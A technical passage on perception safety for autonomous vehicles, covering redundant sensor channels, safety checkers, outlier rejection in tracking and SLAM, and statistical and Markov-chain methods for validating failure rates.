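Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the channels' error rates per hour, and τ₁ and τ₂ the average lengths of their errors in hours. Channel 2 is wrong for a fraction λ₂τ₂ of the time. Errors in channel 1 begin λ₁ times an hour, so λ₁λ₂τ₂ of them per hour begin while channel 2 is already wrong. In the same way, λ₁λ₂τ₁ errors per hour begin in channel 2 while channel 1 is wrong. If errors are rare and independent, the rate at which they overlap is therefore

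λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂).

With both rates at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the result depends enormously on the lengths:

| Average length of errors | Overlaps per hour | Average time between overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| One second in both channels | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² | 180 billion hours |
| Half an hour in both | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| One hour in both | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 million hours |
| 100 hours in one, one second in the other | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |

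Weast's figure is right only if the lengths of the two errors add up to one hour. It greatly overstates the risk from errors that last a second, and greatly understates it if a sensor is out of alignment for 100 hours of driving before anyone notices. Finding such faults quickly can therefore help as much as preventing them. If the car detected the misalignment after one hour instead of 100, overlaps would be 100 times rarer.

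This calculation does not account for errors with a common cause. If 1% of one channel's errors also affect the other, both fail together about once in a million hours, even if every error lasts only a second.

### The dispute over sensor sets

Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, an undated company page, argues for keeping cameras separate from radar and lidar. Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and its production design combines the two systems. Each system is meant to detect everything and build a full model of the road. The company contrasts this with complementary sensors, where each detects only some things and the car builds a single model from all of them.

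Weast doubts that a single fused channel could cope with mud on the front camera, because it was built to rely on all the sensors. Mobileye also claims that a fused system needs hundreds of millions of hours of test data after each software update, while separate channels need only tens of thousands. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, adds that a car with separate channels can continue safely after one fails, whereas a car with early fusion would have to stop driving immediately.

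The claim about test data depends on the two channels' misses being independent. Mobileye's description of its safety method gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' probabilities, which is correct only under that assumption. The channels also can't back each other up for every kind of information. Radar and lidar don't detect the colour of a traffic light, and a map can give the light's position but not its current colour.

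Within each channel, Mobileye also runs different methods side by side as a further safeguard. For example, it detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance in one camera's image and by comparing images from several cameras. This should help with an unfamiliar vehicle, but much less with fog.

If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car brakes whenever either one detects a ghost, an object that isn't there. Weast argues that unnecessary braking is uncomfortable but won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Many drivers don't, and the reports of unnecessary braking in Honda cars include crashes and injuries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit ghosts to the same rate as misses. They add that in heavy fog a lidar's false alarms would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

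The main argument for joint learned fusion is better recognition. In Wang and colleagues' test, the best combined network scored higher than the camera or lidar alone. In Kaul and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes, BEVFusion produced far fewer ghost cars than the two lidar systems.

A fused network doesn't necessarily fail when it loses a sensor. Possenti and colleagues cite several designs built to tolerate weak or missing inputs. They also point out that fusion can hide a fault without identifying the sensor that caused it, so a car still needs separate fault detection.

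Joint fusion makes it harder to show that a vehicle is safe. A higher average score does not show how the network behaves in the rare cases that matter most, and there are no separate channels whose error rates developers could multiply. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that developers can only test such a network directly, which requires a lot of data. The evidence so far favours joint fusion for recognising objects and separate channels for coping when one channel fails. A developer can use both in the same car.

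There are also simpler arguments for camera-only driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who do not recommend camera-only systems for driverless cars, list the camera's advantages as high resolution, visible texture and a low price. Price also matters for safety if cheaper systems reach more cars. Leaving out radar and lidar removes their false detections and the need to keep them aligned with the cameras. Mobileye's camera-only car shows that this kind of driving is possible, though the company gives no error rate for it.

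The main argument against camera-only sensing is that all the cameras depend on visible light. Fog, darkness and low sun can affect several at once, and the vehicle has no other kind of sensor to compensate. Camera-only developers also can't divide the safety target between channels, so if the target is one serious error in 10⁷ hours, the camera system has to achieve that rate by itself.

Tesla's record does not clearly support either side. Complaints about unexpected braking partly coincided with the company's switch to cameras alone, but they had almost stopped by 2026 after software updates, which suggests that radar is not essential for avoiding this kind of false detection.

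Poor visibility is a harder test. In March 2026, NHTSA moved to a more advanced stage of its investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. This step is not a finding that the cars are defective.

In these cars the driver acts as the second channel, and a late warning leaves the driver little time to respond. The driver is not fully independent of the cameras, because both need visible light. Fog or low sun that blinds the cameras also makes it harder for the driver to see what the cameras have missed.

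### A separate check on end-to-end driving

A purely end-to-end network turns sensor data into a path, so engineers have no list of objects to match with a radar's list and no table of reported classes from which to build a measurement model. Part of the noisy-sensor view still applies, because engineers can treat the path as an uncertain reading, measure how often it would be dangerous, and compare it with other evidence before the car follows it.

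One way to do this is with fixed rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a set of them called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and Weast suggests using it to check the decisions of a learned system. One rule gives the smallest safe gap to the car in front. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect, while the rear car first speeds up during its response time and only then brakes:

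gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B).

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can count on, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 40 m. A checker can reject any path that brings the rear car closer than that.

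The formula offers no protection if the front car is missing from the checker's list of objects. A checker that takes this list from the network it is supposed to check will accept a path straight into a car that the network missed. The checker needs its own source of evidence, such as a radar or the unlabelled lidar points that Autoware sends to its planner.

Several developers have added a separate safety layer. Waymo has an onboard layer that checks each path its network proposes. After the Tempe crash, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on during automated driving.

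How much a checker helps depends on how well it works in the situations where the main network fails. In an invented example, the network proposes dangerous paths at a rate of one per 1,000 hours and the checker catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 hours. Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous paths occur in fog, where the checker catches only half, and that it still catches 99% of the others. One then gets through about every 29,000 hours, and nearly three quarters of those failures occur in fog.

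The checker can also reject a good path. If it can do this by itself, its false detections cause braking that the main network would have avoided. Making the checker less sensitive reduces these false alarms but lets through more paths that are dangerous. A less abrupt response to a rejected path, such as slowing down gently while there is still enough room to stop, makes each false alarm less harmful without making the checker miss more dangers.

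## Rejecting measurements that do not fit

A checker can reject a planned path when other evidence shows it is dangerous. Software can likewise reject a single sensor reading that other evidence contradicts, and often has to, because a grossly wrong reading can badly distort an average.

Suppose four readings of a distance are 49.8, 49.9, 50.0 and 50.1 m, and a fifth is 150 m because the radar picked up an echo from something else. Engineers call the fifth reading an outlier, meaning that it is too far from what the other evidence predicts to be ordinary noise. It raises the average to 70 m, and a reading of 1,050 m would raise it to 250 m. An average is the simplest least-squares estimate, the value with the smallest sum of squared mismatches to the readings. One mismatch of 100 m adds as much to that sum as 10,000 mismatches of 1 m, so the estimate moves towards the bad reading, and there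 is no limit to how far it can move. A plain Kalman filter has the same weakness, because it moves its estimate a set share of the way towards every reading it uses.

### The gate

A gate is a threshold on the mismatch between a reading and its prediction, beyond which the software does not use the reading. A mismatch of 3 m may be normal for a distant object seen by a camera and absurd for a nearby one measured by lidar, so the software first divides the mismatch by its expected size. For a position in two dimensions, with unrelated errors in the two directions,

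d² = (Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)².

Δx and Δy are the mismatches, and σx and σy are their typical sizes, which include the uncertainty of both the prediction and the sensor. If the errors follow bell curves of those sizes, a gate with threshold g rejects a good reading with probability e^(−g/2), which is 1% for g = 9.21.

If the prediction is typically wrong by 0.5 m in each direction and the detector by 1 m, the expected variance of their difference is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 m² in each direction. A detection 2 m from the prediction in both directions has d² = 8/1.25 = 6.4 and passes, while one 3 m away in one direction and 2 m in the other has d² = 13/1.25 = 10.4 and fails.

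Losing 1% of good readings is usually harmless, since another frame arrives a tenth of a second later. But the loss stays at 1% only if the software assumes the right error sizes. If real errors are twice as large as assumed, the same gate rejects 32% of good readings. A gate also accepts any wrong reading that lands near the prediction.

### Random sample consensus

Sometimes there is no prediction to compare a reading with. To work out how a camera moved between two images, software finds distinctive points in each and pairs those that look alike, and many of the pairs may be wrong. Fischler and Bolles (1981), in *Random Sample Consensus*, introduced a method for data with many gross errors, now known as RANSAC:

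1. Pick at random the smallest number of readings that determines an answer. For two views of a flat surface, that is four pairs of points.
2. Calculate the answer from those readings alone.
3. Count how many of all the readings agree with it to within a set tolerance.
4. Repeat many times and keep the answer with the most agreement. Most versions then refine it using all the readings that agree.

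The method needs at least one sample without outliers. If a share p of the readings is good and each sample has k readings, a sample is entirely good with probability of about pᵏ. The number of trials N needed to draw a good sample with probability s is therefore

N ≥ ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − pᵏ).

With half outliers and samples of four, pᵏ is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. For 99% confidence, ln(0.01)/ln(0.9375) is 71.4, so the software needs 72 trials. The number rises steeply with the share of outliers and the size of the sample:

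| Outliers | Samples of 2 | Samples of 4 | Samples of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| 50% | 17 | 72 | 588 |
| 80% | 113 | 2,876 | about 360,000 |

Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, point out that this standard formula overestimates the chance of drawing a good sample when there are few readings, because each good reading drawn leaves fewer good ones to draw. With ten good pairs out of 20, the chance that a sample of four contains only good pairs is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17, or 4.3%. The software then needs 104 trials for a 99% chance of drawing at least one such sample. The standard formula stops at 72, which gives a 96% chance. When they fitted ellipses to points of which 80% were outliers, using the exact formula took 49% more trials and improved the accuracy score by up to 6%.

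The answer with the most support may still be wrong. If a passing bus fills most of both images, the largest group of agreeing points describes the movement of the bus.

### Robust cost functions

Sampling is impractical for a map with thousands of unknown positions, because no small sample determines them all. Engineers can instead keep every reading and change how heavily they penalize large mismatches.

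The Huber cost squares small mismatches but rises in a straight line beyond a threshold, which limits but does not eliminate an outlier's influence. With a threshold of 1 m, the five distance readings give an estimate of 50.2 m, whether the bad reading is 150 m or 1,050 m. Truncated least squares holds the cost constant beyond the threshold, so the bad reading has no influence and the estimate is 49.95 m, the average of the four good readings.

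The drawback is that a truncated cost can have several low points. If the calculation starts at 150 m, the four good readings are all beyond the threshold and have no pull, so the estimate stays at 150 m. Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019), in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, avoid the need for a good starting guess. They begin with a cost close to ordinary least squares, which is much easier to minimise, and change it gradually into the robust one. One of their two versions uses the Geman–McClure cost, c²r²/(c² + r²), where r is the mismatch and c is the largest mismatch expected of a good reading. This cost levels off at c². The method works in rounds:

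1. Solve an ordinary least-squares problem in which each reading has a weight. All the weights start at 1.
2. Give each reading the new weight w = (μc² / (r² + μc²))².
3. Divide μ by 1.4 and repeat until it falls below 1.

The control number μ starts at twice the largest squared mismatch divided by c². If c is 1 m and the worst reading is 10 m off, μ starts at 200. That reading gets a weight of 0.44, and one that is 0.5 m off gets 0.998. If the mismatches stayed the same as μ fell to 1, the weights would fall to 0.0001 and 0.64. In practice, the estimate moves towards the good readings as the bad ones lose weight, so the good readings end up with smaller mismatches and higher weights than they would otherwise have. Yang and colleagues cannot guarantee that the method finds the best answer.

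### How one false match bends a map

A robot that maps a building estimates its movement from one frame to the next, and the small errors add up to drift. To correct the drift, it uses a place recogniser, now often a neural network, which turns each image into a list of numbers and looks for an earlier image with a similar list. If the recogniser finds one, it reports that the robot has returned to a known place, and the mapping software links the two positions, which can remove most of the drift if the match is correct. A false match can severely distort the map, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), so designers often prefer missing some true matches to accepting false ones.

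Suppose two warehouse aisles 20 m apart look alike and the recogniser reports them as the same place. Keeping them 20 m apart on the map would give a squared error of 20² = 400. If the robot took 100 steps between the aisles and every measurement counts equally, spreading the error across the steps makes each one wrong by about 0.2 m, for a total squared error of about 4. Least squares therefore places one aisle on top of the other and shifts every position in between.

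Spreading the error can also keep a gate from detecting it. If a step is typically wrong by 0.1 m, a mismatch of 0.2 m is not unusual, and a gate that tests each measurement separately will accept the false match. *TACO* (Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer, 2026) describes this weakness, which is greatest on long stretches without any confirmed match. Its method gives the robot's own movement more weight during the calculation. If each step in the example had ten times as much weight, the false match would still have a mismatch of 1.8 m, 18 times the typical error, and the gate would reject it.

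In *ROVER*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from false place matches at four sites with many look-alike places. They ran existing mapping systems with place matching off, with it on, and with an added check of their own, and compared the typical error in the robot's path, in metres.

| Site | Matching off | Matching on | Matching with added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel rooms (simulated) | 0.67 | 2.17 | 0.11 |
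| Warehouse | 0.56 | 15.50 | 0.56 |
| Building with escalators | 1.14 | 2.49 | 1.00 |
| Similar office floors | 0.48 | 1.99 | 0.40 |

At all four sites, the standard systems did better without place matching. In the warehouse, the robot never returned to a place it had already visited, so every match was false.

These systems already test each match by pairing points in the two images and counting the pairs that RANSAC keeps. One system requires 40. The test is weak when different places look the same. On the office floors, a setting that kept 52% of true matches also let through 37% of false ones. On the KITTI street recordings, a setting that kept 66% of true matches let through only 16% of false ones.

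The mapping systems in the table use an older place recogniser built on hand-designed image features. Learned recognisers did worse on these sites. With a threshold strict enough to exclude every false match, four learned recognisers each kept less than 5% of true matches on average over five datasets, while the older one kept 32% and Yu and colleagues' check kept 85%. (The published averages are higher for most of the rival methods, apparently because the team divided the sum of five results by four.) The datasets all contain repetitive scenes, so they are close to a worst case. But in *Loop Closure using AnyLoc Visual Place Recognition in DPV-SLAM* (2026), a learned recogniser found more loops than the older type in all three places tested.

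### How many false matches a map can survive

Sünderhauf and Protzel (2012), in *Switchable Constraints for Robust Pose Graph SLAM*, gave each match a switch s between 0 (off) and 1 (on), with a penalty for turning it off. With their settings, a match costs

s²d² + (1 − s)²,

where d is its mismatch divided by the expected size. The cost is lowest at s = 1/(1 + d²), so a match with ten times the expected mismatch is about 99% off. Putting that value of s back into the formula gives d²/(1 + d²), which is the Geman–McClure cost again.

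They added up to 1,000 false matches to standard test maps. In the smallest map, which had 894 true matches, adding 1,000 made 53% of the matches false. Two of 2,500 trials failed. In one, the typical position error between neighbouring points rose from under a millimetre to 6 m. Each failure came from one false match that the software left on. It correctly switched off the other 299 in one trial and the other 749 in the other. Least squares with the Huber cost already failed with 100 false matches among 2,099 true ones.

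Later experiments give a similar picture, though they measure success in different ways:

| Experiment | False matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, first map | Up to 40% | Path error hardly changed |
| Yang and colleagues, first map | 70–80% | Path error still acceptable |
| Yang and colleagues, second map | 90% | The truncated version still worked |
| Olivastri and colleagues, flat maps | Up to 50% | Over 90% of runs succeeded |
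| Olivastri and colleagues, 3D maps | Up to 50% | 83% of runs succeeded |

Ordinary least squares performed badly at every level of false matches in Yang and colleagues' test, but their own method is slow for a moving robot. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) reports that it often takes several seconds, while a standard calculation takes milliseconds. Olivastri and colleagues' method took about 45 milliseconds on flat maps and 100 on 3D maps. Robust methods may be unnecessary if the matches are good. In a test with six robots, *3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026) found that a robust method offered limited benefits.

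Yang and colleagues generated their false matches at random, and random errors are rarely consistent with one another. In practice, false matches often come in groups, because a robot driving down a corridor that looks like another produces them in frame after frame. Sünderhauf and Protzel tested groups of 20 consecutive false matches, and their method worked on well-connected maps. It failed in a parking garage where only two driveways connected the four decks. When a group of false matches linked two decks, there was too little other evidence to contradict it, and the method did no better than ordinary least squares.

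In mapping, the damage from false matches depends less on their number than on where they fall and how much weight the software gives them. *One year in a forest* (2026) describes a radar system whose place matching, which is not learned, improved one run and made the other 48 worse. In those 48 runs it reported 9,860 matches, nearly all false. Most matches in the learned system DROID-SLAM were also false, but they did little harm because its network gives each match a confidence value.

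### Checking matches against each other

A robot can check two matches against each other. Suppose it matches frame 500 to frame 100 and frame 520 to frame 120. If both matches are correct, the robot must have made the same movement between frames 500 and 520 as between frames 100 and 120, apart from any difference in its exact position at each place. If it moved 10 m north the first time and 10 m east the second, at least one match is false.

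The software can test every pair in this way and keep the largest group in which all pairs agree. Fifty matches make only 1,225 pairs but about 10¹⁵ possible groups, so practical methods use shortcuts. Olivastri and colleagues test each new match against those already accepted. A false match accepted early can cause the software to reject true ones later, so the method periodically re-examines recent matches with Sünderhauf and Protzel's switches. If any switches fall below 0.9, it drops those matches and recalculates the map.

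A robot can use the order in which it sees places by matching sequences of images. *OpenSeqSLAM2.0* (2018) describes a well-known method for this, SeqSLAM, which shrinks and simplifies the images, then compares each new image with each stored one to make a grid of differences. It looks for a line of small differences across the grid, where a run of new images matches a run of stored ones in order, and then discards weak matches. In *2D Visual Place Recognition for Domestic Service Robots at Night* (2016), position errors shrank as the sequences grew from one frame to ten.

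*Sequential Place Learning* (2021), which uses a neural network for this task, found every true match without a false one in all but one condition of a benchmark. In that condition it found 2.5% of the true matches, while an older method found 22.9%. Longer sequences can't help when one whole corridor looks like another, for the same reason that a window rule can't remove a long run of errors. Consistency checks also fail there, because the false matches agree with one another. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) note in *GraphTinker* that existing methods tend to fail when most matches are false.

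Yu and colleagues' check provisionally adds each match to the map, recalculates the robot's path and measures how far the path has moved. It rejects the match if the typical shift exceeds 0.5 m indoors or 1 m outdoors. This works well while drift is small. But after a long drive, a true match may need to move the path by several metres, and the check would reject it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold becomes too strict as drift grows.

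### When the surprising reading is true

The same problem is more serious when the surprising reading comes from a person. Suppose a robot drives along a wall that is already on its map. Of 1,000 lidar points in a frame, 970 fit the wall and 30 lie a metre in front of it. Truncated least squares gives those 30 points no weight, which is right for estimating the robot's position, but the points may be someone's legs. If the software deletes them instead of only leaving them out of the position estimate, the robot may drive into the person.

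Position estimation and obstacle detection need different rules for rejecting measurements because their mistakes have different consequences. A robot usually has many readings of its own position, so discarding a good one slightly reduces precision, while accepting a bad one can ruin the map. In obstacle detection, a single reading may be the only evidence of a person in the road. Rejecting it can lead to that person's death, while keeping it for another frame slows the vehicle slightly at most.

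A person's absence from the map or the previous frame is only weak evidence that nobody is there now, so a tracker should use a gate only to decide which track a detection belongs to. A detection that fails every gate should start a tentative track. The planner should also receive the unlabelled lidar points, as it does in Autoware.

A car can keep every unexpected report without braking hard for each one. Suppose such a report is ten times as likely to be a ghost as a person. If a real person has a 90% chance of appearing again in the next frame and a ghost has a 1% chance of recurring in the same place, a second report raises the probability of a person from about 9% to 90%. If ghosts recur half the time, the second report raises it only to 15%. The car then needs evidence from a different sensor, and should slow down while it waits if the object could be in its path.

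### When repeated rejection means the prediction is wrong

A gate that keeps 99% of good readings would reject five good ones in a row about once in ten billion tries, if their errors were independent. Five rejections in a row therefore suggest that either the sensor or the prediction is wrong.

Suppose a tracker predicts that the car ahead will hold its speed, but the car brakes at 6 m/s². If the gate rejects the detections, the predicted position is 3 m too far ahead after one second and 12 m after two. A Kalman filter's uncertainty grows when it receives no measurements, which widens the gate. But if its settings allow for too little braking, the gate widens too slowly, and the filter keeps rejecting correct detections as its prediction error grows.

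Engineers can watch for this by averaging d² over recent frames, including the readings that the gate rejected. In two dimensions the average should be about 2, and over 20 independent frames it would exceed 3.2 only 1% of the time. Errors in neighbouring frames are often related, so engineers need to set the alarm level from recorded drives.

Rejected readings help show what went wrong. If they scatter widely, the sensor is probably at fault. If they follow a smooth path and a second sensor agrees with them, the prediction is probably wrong, and the tracker should start a new track from them. If camera readings agree with one another but radar readings still match the prediction, the camera may have been knocked out of alignment. If the cause is unclear, the tracker can keep both the old track and the new one, and the planner can leave room for both.

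## Testing the recogniser together with the rest of the system

Voting, fusion and gates all change how many of the recogniser's errors reach the planner, so the recogniser's own error rate does not show how often the whole car will fail. The most direct way to find out is to drive the car and count its failures, but for the rarest failures this takes far too long.

### How many hours without a failure are enough

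Suppose serious failures occur at a steady rate of λ per hour, and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The probability of driving n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. If a car drives n hours without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below

3/n per hour.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the accident rate of an average driver in Germany at about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Testers could show that a car does at least as well with 300,000 accident-free hours of driving. A thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, would drive that many hours in a month.

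The target of 10⁻⁹ per hour that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set requires three billion hours of testing, which would take ten thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night. A car that only just met the target would have only a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the target. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, so the testers would need 4.7 billion hours in total.

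The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three billion hours in dry weather would say little about snow.

### Why new software can restart the count

Driving hours are evidence about the software version that was running at the time. Retraining a recogniser can change all its weights, so the new version may fail on images that the old one handled correctly, even if it makes fewer errors overall. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 70 hours a week each and receives new software every week. Each version drives at most 70,000 hours, so the bound stays at about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, however many years the fleet drives.

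Developers can still use some of the old evidence by running recorded sensor data through the new recogniser and comparing its outputs with the old one's. But if the car would have braked earlier with the new recogniser, the recording after that point no longer shows what the car would have encountered.

When the target failure rate is very low, an engineer needs extremely strong reasons to treat a change as harmless. If there is a 1% chance that an update has introduced a failure that occurs once per million hours, the expected failure rate rises by 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Validating sensor channels separately reduces the hours of testing needed, but only if the channels rarely fail together.

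### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

Engineers can calculate some failure probabilities instead of waiting for failures if they have a measurement model for the recogniser and a description of what the controller does after each report. Together these form a Markov chain like the two-state model of misses, but its states also include what the car is doing.

Take a car that approaches a pedestrian and has time for four looks at her. The recogniser detects her in 90% of looks, and the car brakes after two detections in a row. The chain needs only three states: the last look was a miss (or there has been no look yet), the last look was a detection, and the car is braking. From the first state, a detection moves the system to the second. From the second, another detection starts the braking, while a miss moves the system back to the first. Repeating this step four times gives:

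| After look | Last look a miss | One detection so far in a row | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 9% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 97.2% |

The car fails to brake in time in 2.8% of approaches. Halving the recogniser's miss rate from 10% to 5% reduces this to 0.7%, while keeping the miss rate at 10% and adding two more looks reduces it to 0.4%. Starting to look earlier, or driving more slowly, can therefore help more than a much better recogniser.

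The 2.8% is correct only if the looks are independent. If misses still occur in 10% of looks but come in runs of ten on average, the same three states give a failure probability of 9.0%. Only the transition probabilities change, so this calculation can include repeated errors if the engineer has measured them.

Badithela and colleagues give a general method for building such chains. For each state of the car and each possible report, the method looks up the state the controller would choose next. It then adds that report's probability, taken from the confusion matrix, to the probability of the transition between the two states. A standard program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the car meets a stated requirement.

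In the example, the road has 65 cells, and a pedestrian may be on the pavement next to cell 57. The car moves up to ten cells per step and can change its speed by one cell per step. It must stop at cell 56 if and only if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop earlier. When there is a pedestrian, the recogniser reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, another object with probability 2/15, and nothing with probability 3/15. The controller treats each report as true.

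A car that starts at a speed of 10 needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is all the distance it has. It slows down whether the report is "pedestrian" or "object", so each of the first nine reports must be one of those, and the tenth must be "pedestrian". The probability that it stops is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089.

The paper's figure of 0.895 has a misplaced decimal point. A car limited to a speed of 1 can stop within a single step, so only the last report matters. With the same recogniser, this car stops with probability 10/15, or 67%.

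The 9% is so low partly because the controller has no memory, so one mistaken report of an empty pavement is enough to spoil the stop. A tracker would smooth out many of these errors. Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between misses and false reports of pedestrians. Settings that made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian also made it more likely to stop unnecessarily, and no setting was best for all the requirements.

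### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the same idea to TaxiNet, the Boeing network whose confusion matrix for headings appears earlier. They divided the aircraft's distance from the centre line into five classes and its heading into three (straight, left and right). A simple controller uses the classes the network reports to steer left, right or straight ahead. The team calculated the probability that the aircraft would ever stray more than 8 m from the centre line, which would take it off the taxiway, or turn more than 35 degrees from the line.

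They also tested a run-time guard, which rejects some images before the controller uses the network's answer. An algorithm searched 5,554 test images for patterns in the network's internal values that occurred only when the network's answer was wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. One such pattern matched 755 images. If a new image matches one of the selected patterns, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row.

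The paper shows the failure probabilities only in graphs, but the published model is small enough to work through for the first three moves. The last two rows of the table come from that calculation, for an aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Position class correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading class correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
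| Heading to the right reported as to the left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Turns too far within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The guard improved the network's accuracy only modestly but more than halved both failure probabilities, largely because it happened to remove most of the dangerous mistakes (fourth row). The aircraft turns too far mainly when it is already heading right and the network reports that it is heading left, because the controller then steers further right. The network more often reports a heading to the right as straight, but that mistake rarely makes the aircraft turn too far. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between the two mistakes.

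The model assumes that whether each new picture passes the guard is independent of earlier results. Since the guard rejects 17.9% of images, the probability of ten rejections in a row would then be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if a dirty lens or a patch of glare causes the first rejection, the next nine pictures will probably fail too, and the system will give up far more often than this. The model also assumes that errors in successive moves are independent of each other, as are errors in position and heading.

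The model checker needed less than a tenth of a second to calculate results for a model with 30 steps. Confidence intervals for the results took much longer, and the team could calculate them within two hours only for periods of up to three moves.

### Checking the model in a new place

A chain built from images of one airport may be wrong at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure whether the chain still fits at the new airport.

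The team replaces each probability in the chain with a confidence interval. The model checker then finds the worst combination of probabilities within those intervals and calculates the chance of a safe run in that case. Next, the team collects data in the new place and uses them to calculate the probability that the true values there lie within the old intervals. The result is a guarantee in two parts, such as "we are 95% confident that at least 99% of runs will be safe."

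Suppose a recogniser detected 90 of 100 pedestrians in the original tests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 82.4% to 95.1% for its detection rate. If it detects 180 of 200 pedestrians in a new city, the probability that its true rate there lies within that interval is over 99%. If it detects only 160 of 200, the probability falls to about 17%, and the old safety calculation should no longer be trusted. A rate outside the interval is a reason to redo the calculation, but it does not prove that the recogniser is dangerous, because a better recogniser that detected 198 of 200 would also fall outside.

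Wide intervals make the model more likely to fit a new place, but they also lower the worst-case chance of a safe run.

How the confidences are summarised matters more. The method gives a separate confidence for each state of the system, such as each range of positions and speeds. Using the lowest is cautious, but states with little data then lower the result. Peper and colleagues therefore prefer the median. But the median can stay high even if the model is badly wrong in almost half of the states, and those could include the states where a failure is most dangerous. For a car, it would be safer to require a good fit in every state from which a crash is possible, and to collect more data where there is too little.

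Peper and colleagues report that their check reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones, but they tested it only on a synthetic route-following task and a simulated car that climbs a hill. Their model also resamples the surrounding conditions at every step, so it does not represent a patch of fog that lasts for minutes.

### Putting errors in on purpose

A Markov chain with a few dozen states leaves out most of what happens in traffic. A driving simulator includes more of it and lets testers create rare errors as often as they like. In error injection, testers disturb either the raw sensor data, which also tests the recogniser, or the list of objects the planner receives, which tests everything after the recogniser.

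Suppose a certain error occurs once per 10,000 hours of driving and leads to a collision in 5% of cases. On the road, testers would wait 200,000 hours on average for one such collision. In 1,000 simulated runs that all contain the error, they would see about 50 collisions. They can then estimate the real collision rate by multiplying the measured 5% by the error's real frequency, which they must still measure from real data.

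Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues altered the object list in this way in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. A simple controller predicted gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to pass through one. The team ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them, spread over 200 combinations of error type, size, probability and duration. Even the runs without injected errors had some ordinary sensor noise.

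The study reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of a collision in runs with injected errors to the odds in runs without them. The last column below is an estimate from the published odds and their standard errors.

| Injected error | Odds ratio | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| One vehicle missed | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| All vehicles in a blind region missed | 4.92 | 6.0% |
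| Directions rotated | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Ghost vehicle | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Reports delayed | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Distances wrong by a fixed percentage | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.9% |

The team set the probability of an error at five levels. Collisions did not increase significantly at 1% or 5%, but the odds ratio for a collision was 2.36 at 10%, 3.47 at 25% and 8.53 at 50%.

The effect of an error also depended on its location. Rotating the reported directions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision about sevenfold, while the same rotation to the left made no significant difference. The odds were six times as high as without errors when the missed or ghost vehicle was the first of the five, but only a quarter as high as without errors when it was the third. Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge that these differences depend on the layout of this one crossing.

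The experiment also compared intermittent errors, which the program switched on or off at random about 70 times a second, with permanent ones. For permanent errors, the program chose at random at the start of each run whether to keep the error on throughout. The odds ratio was 2.34 for intermittent errors and 3.86 for permanent ones. These figures understate the difference because the five probabilities average 18%, so about four in five of the "permanent" runs contained no injected error. If those runs were as safe as the comparison group, about 20% of the runs that did contain a permanent error ended in a collision.

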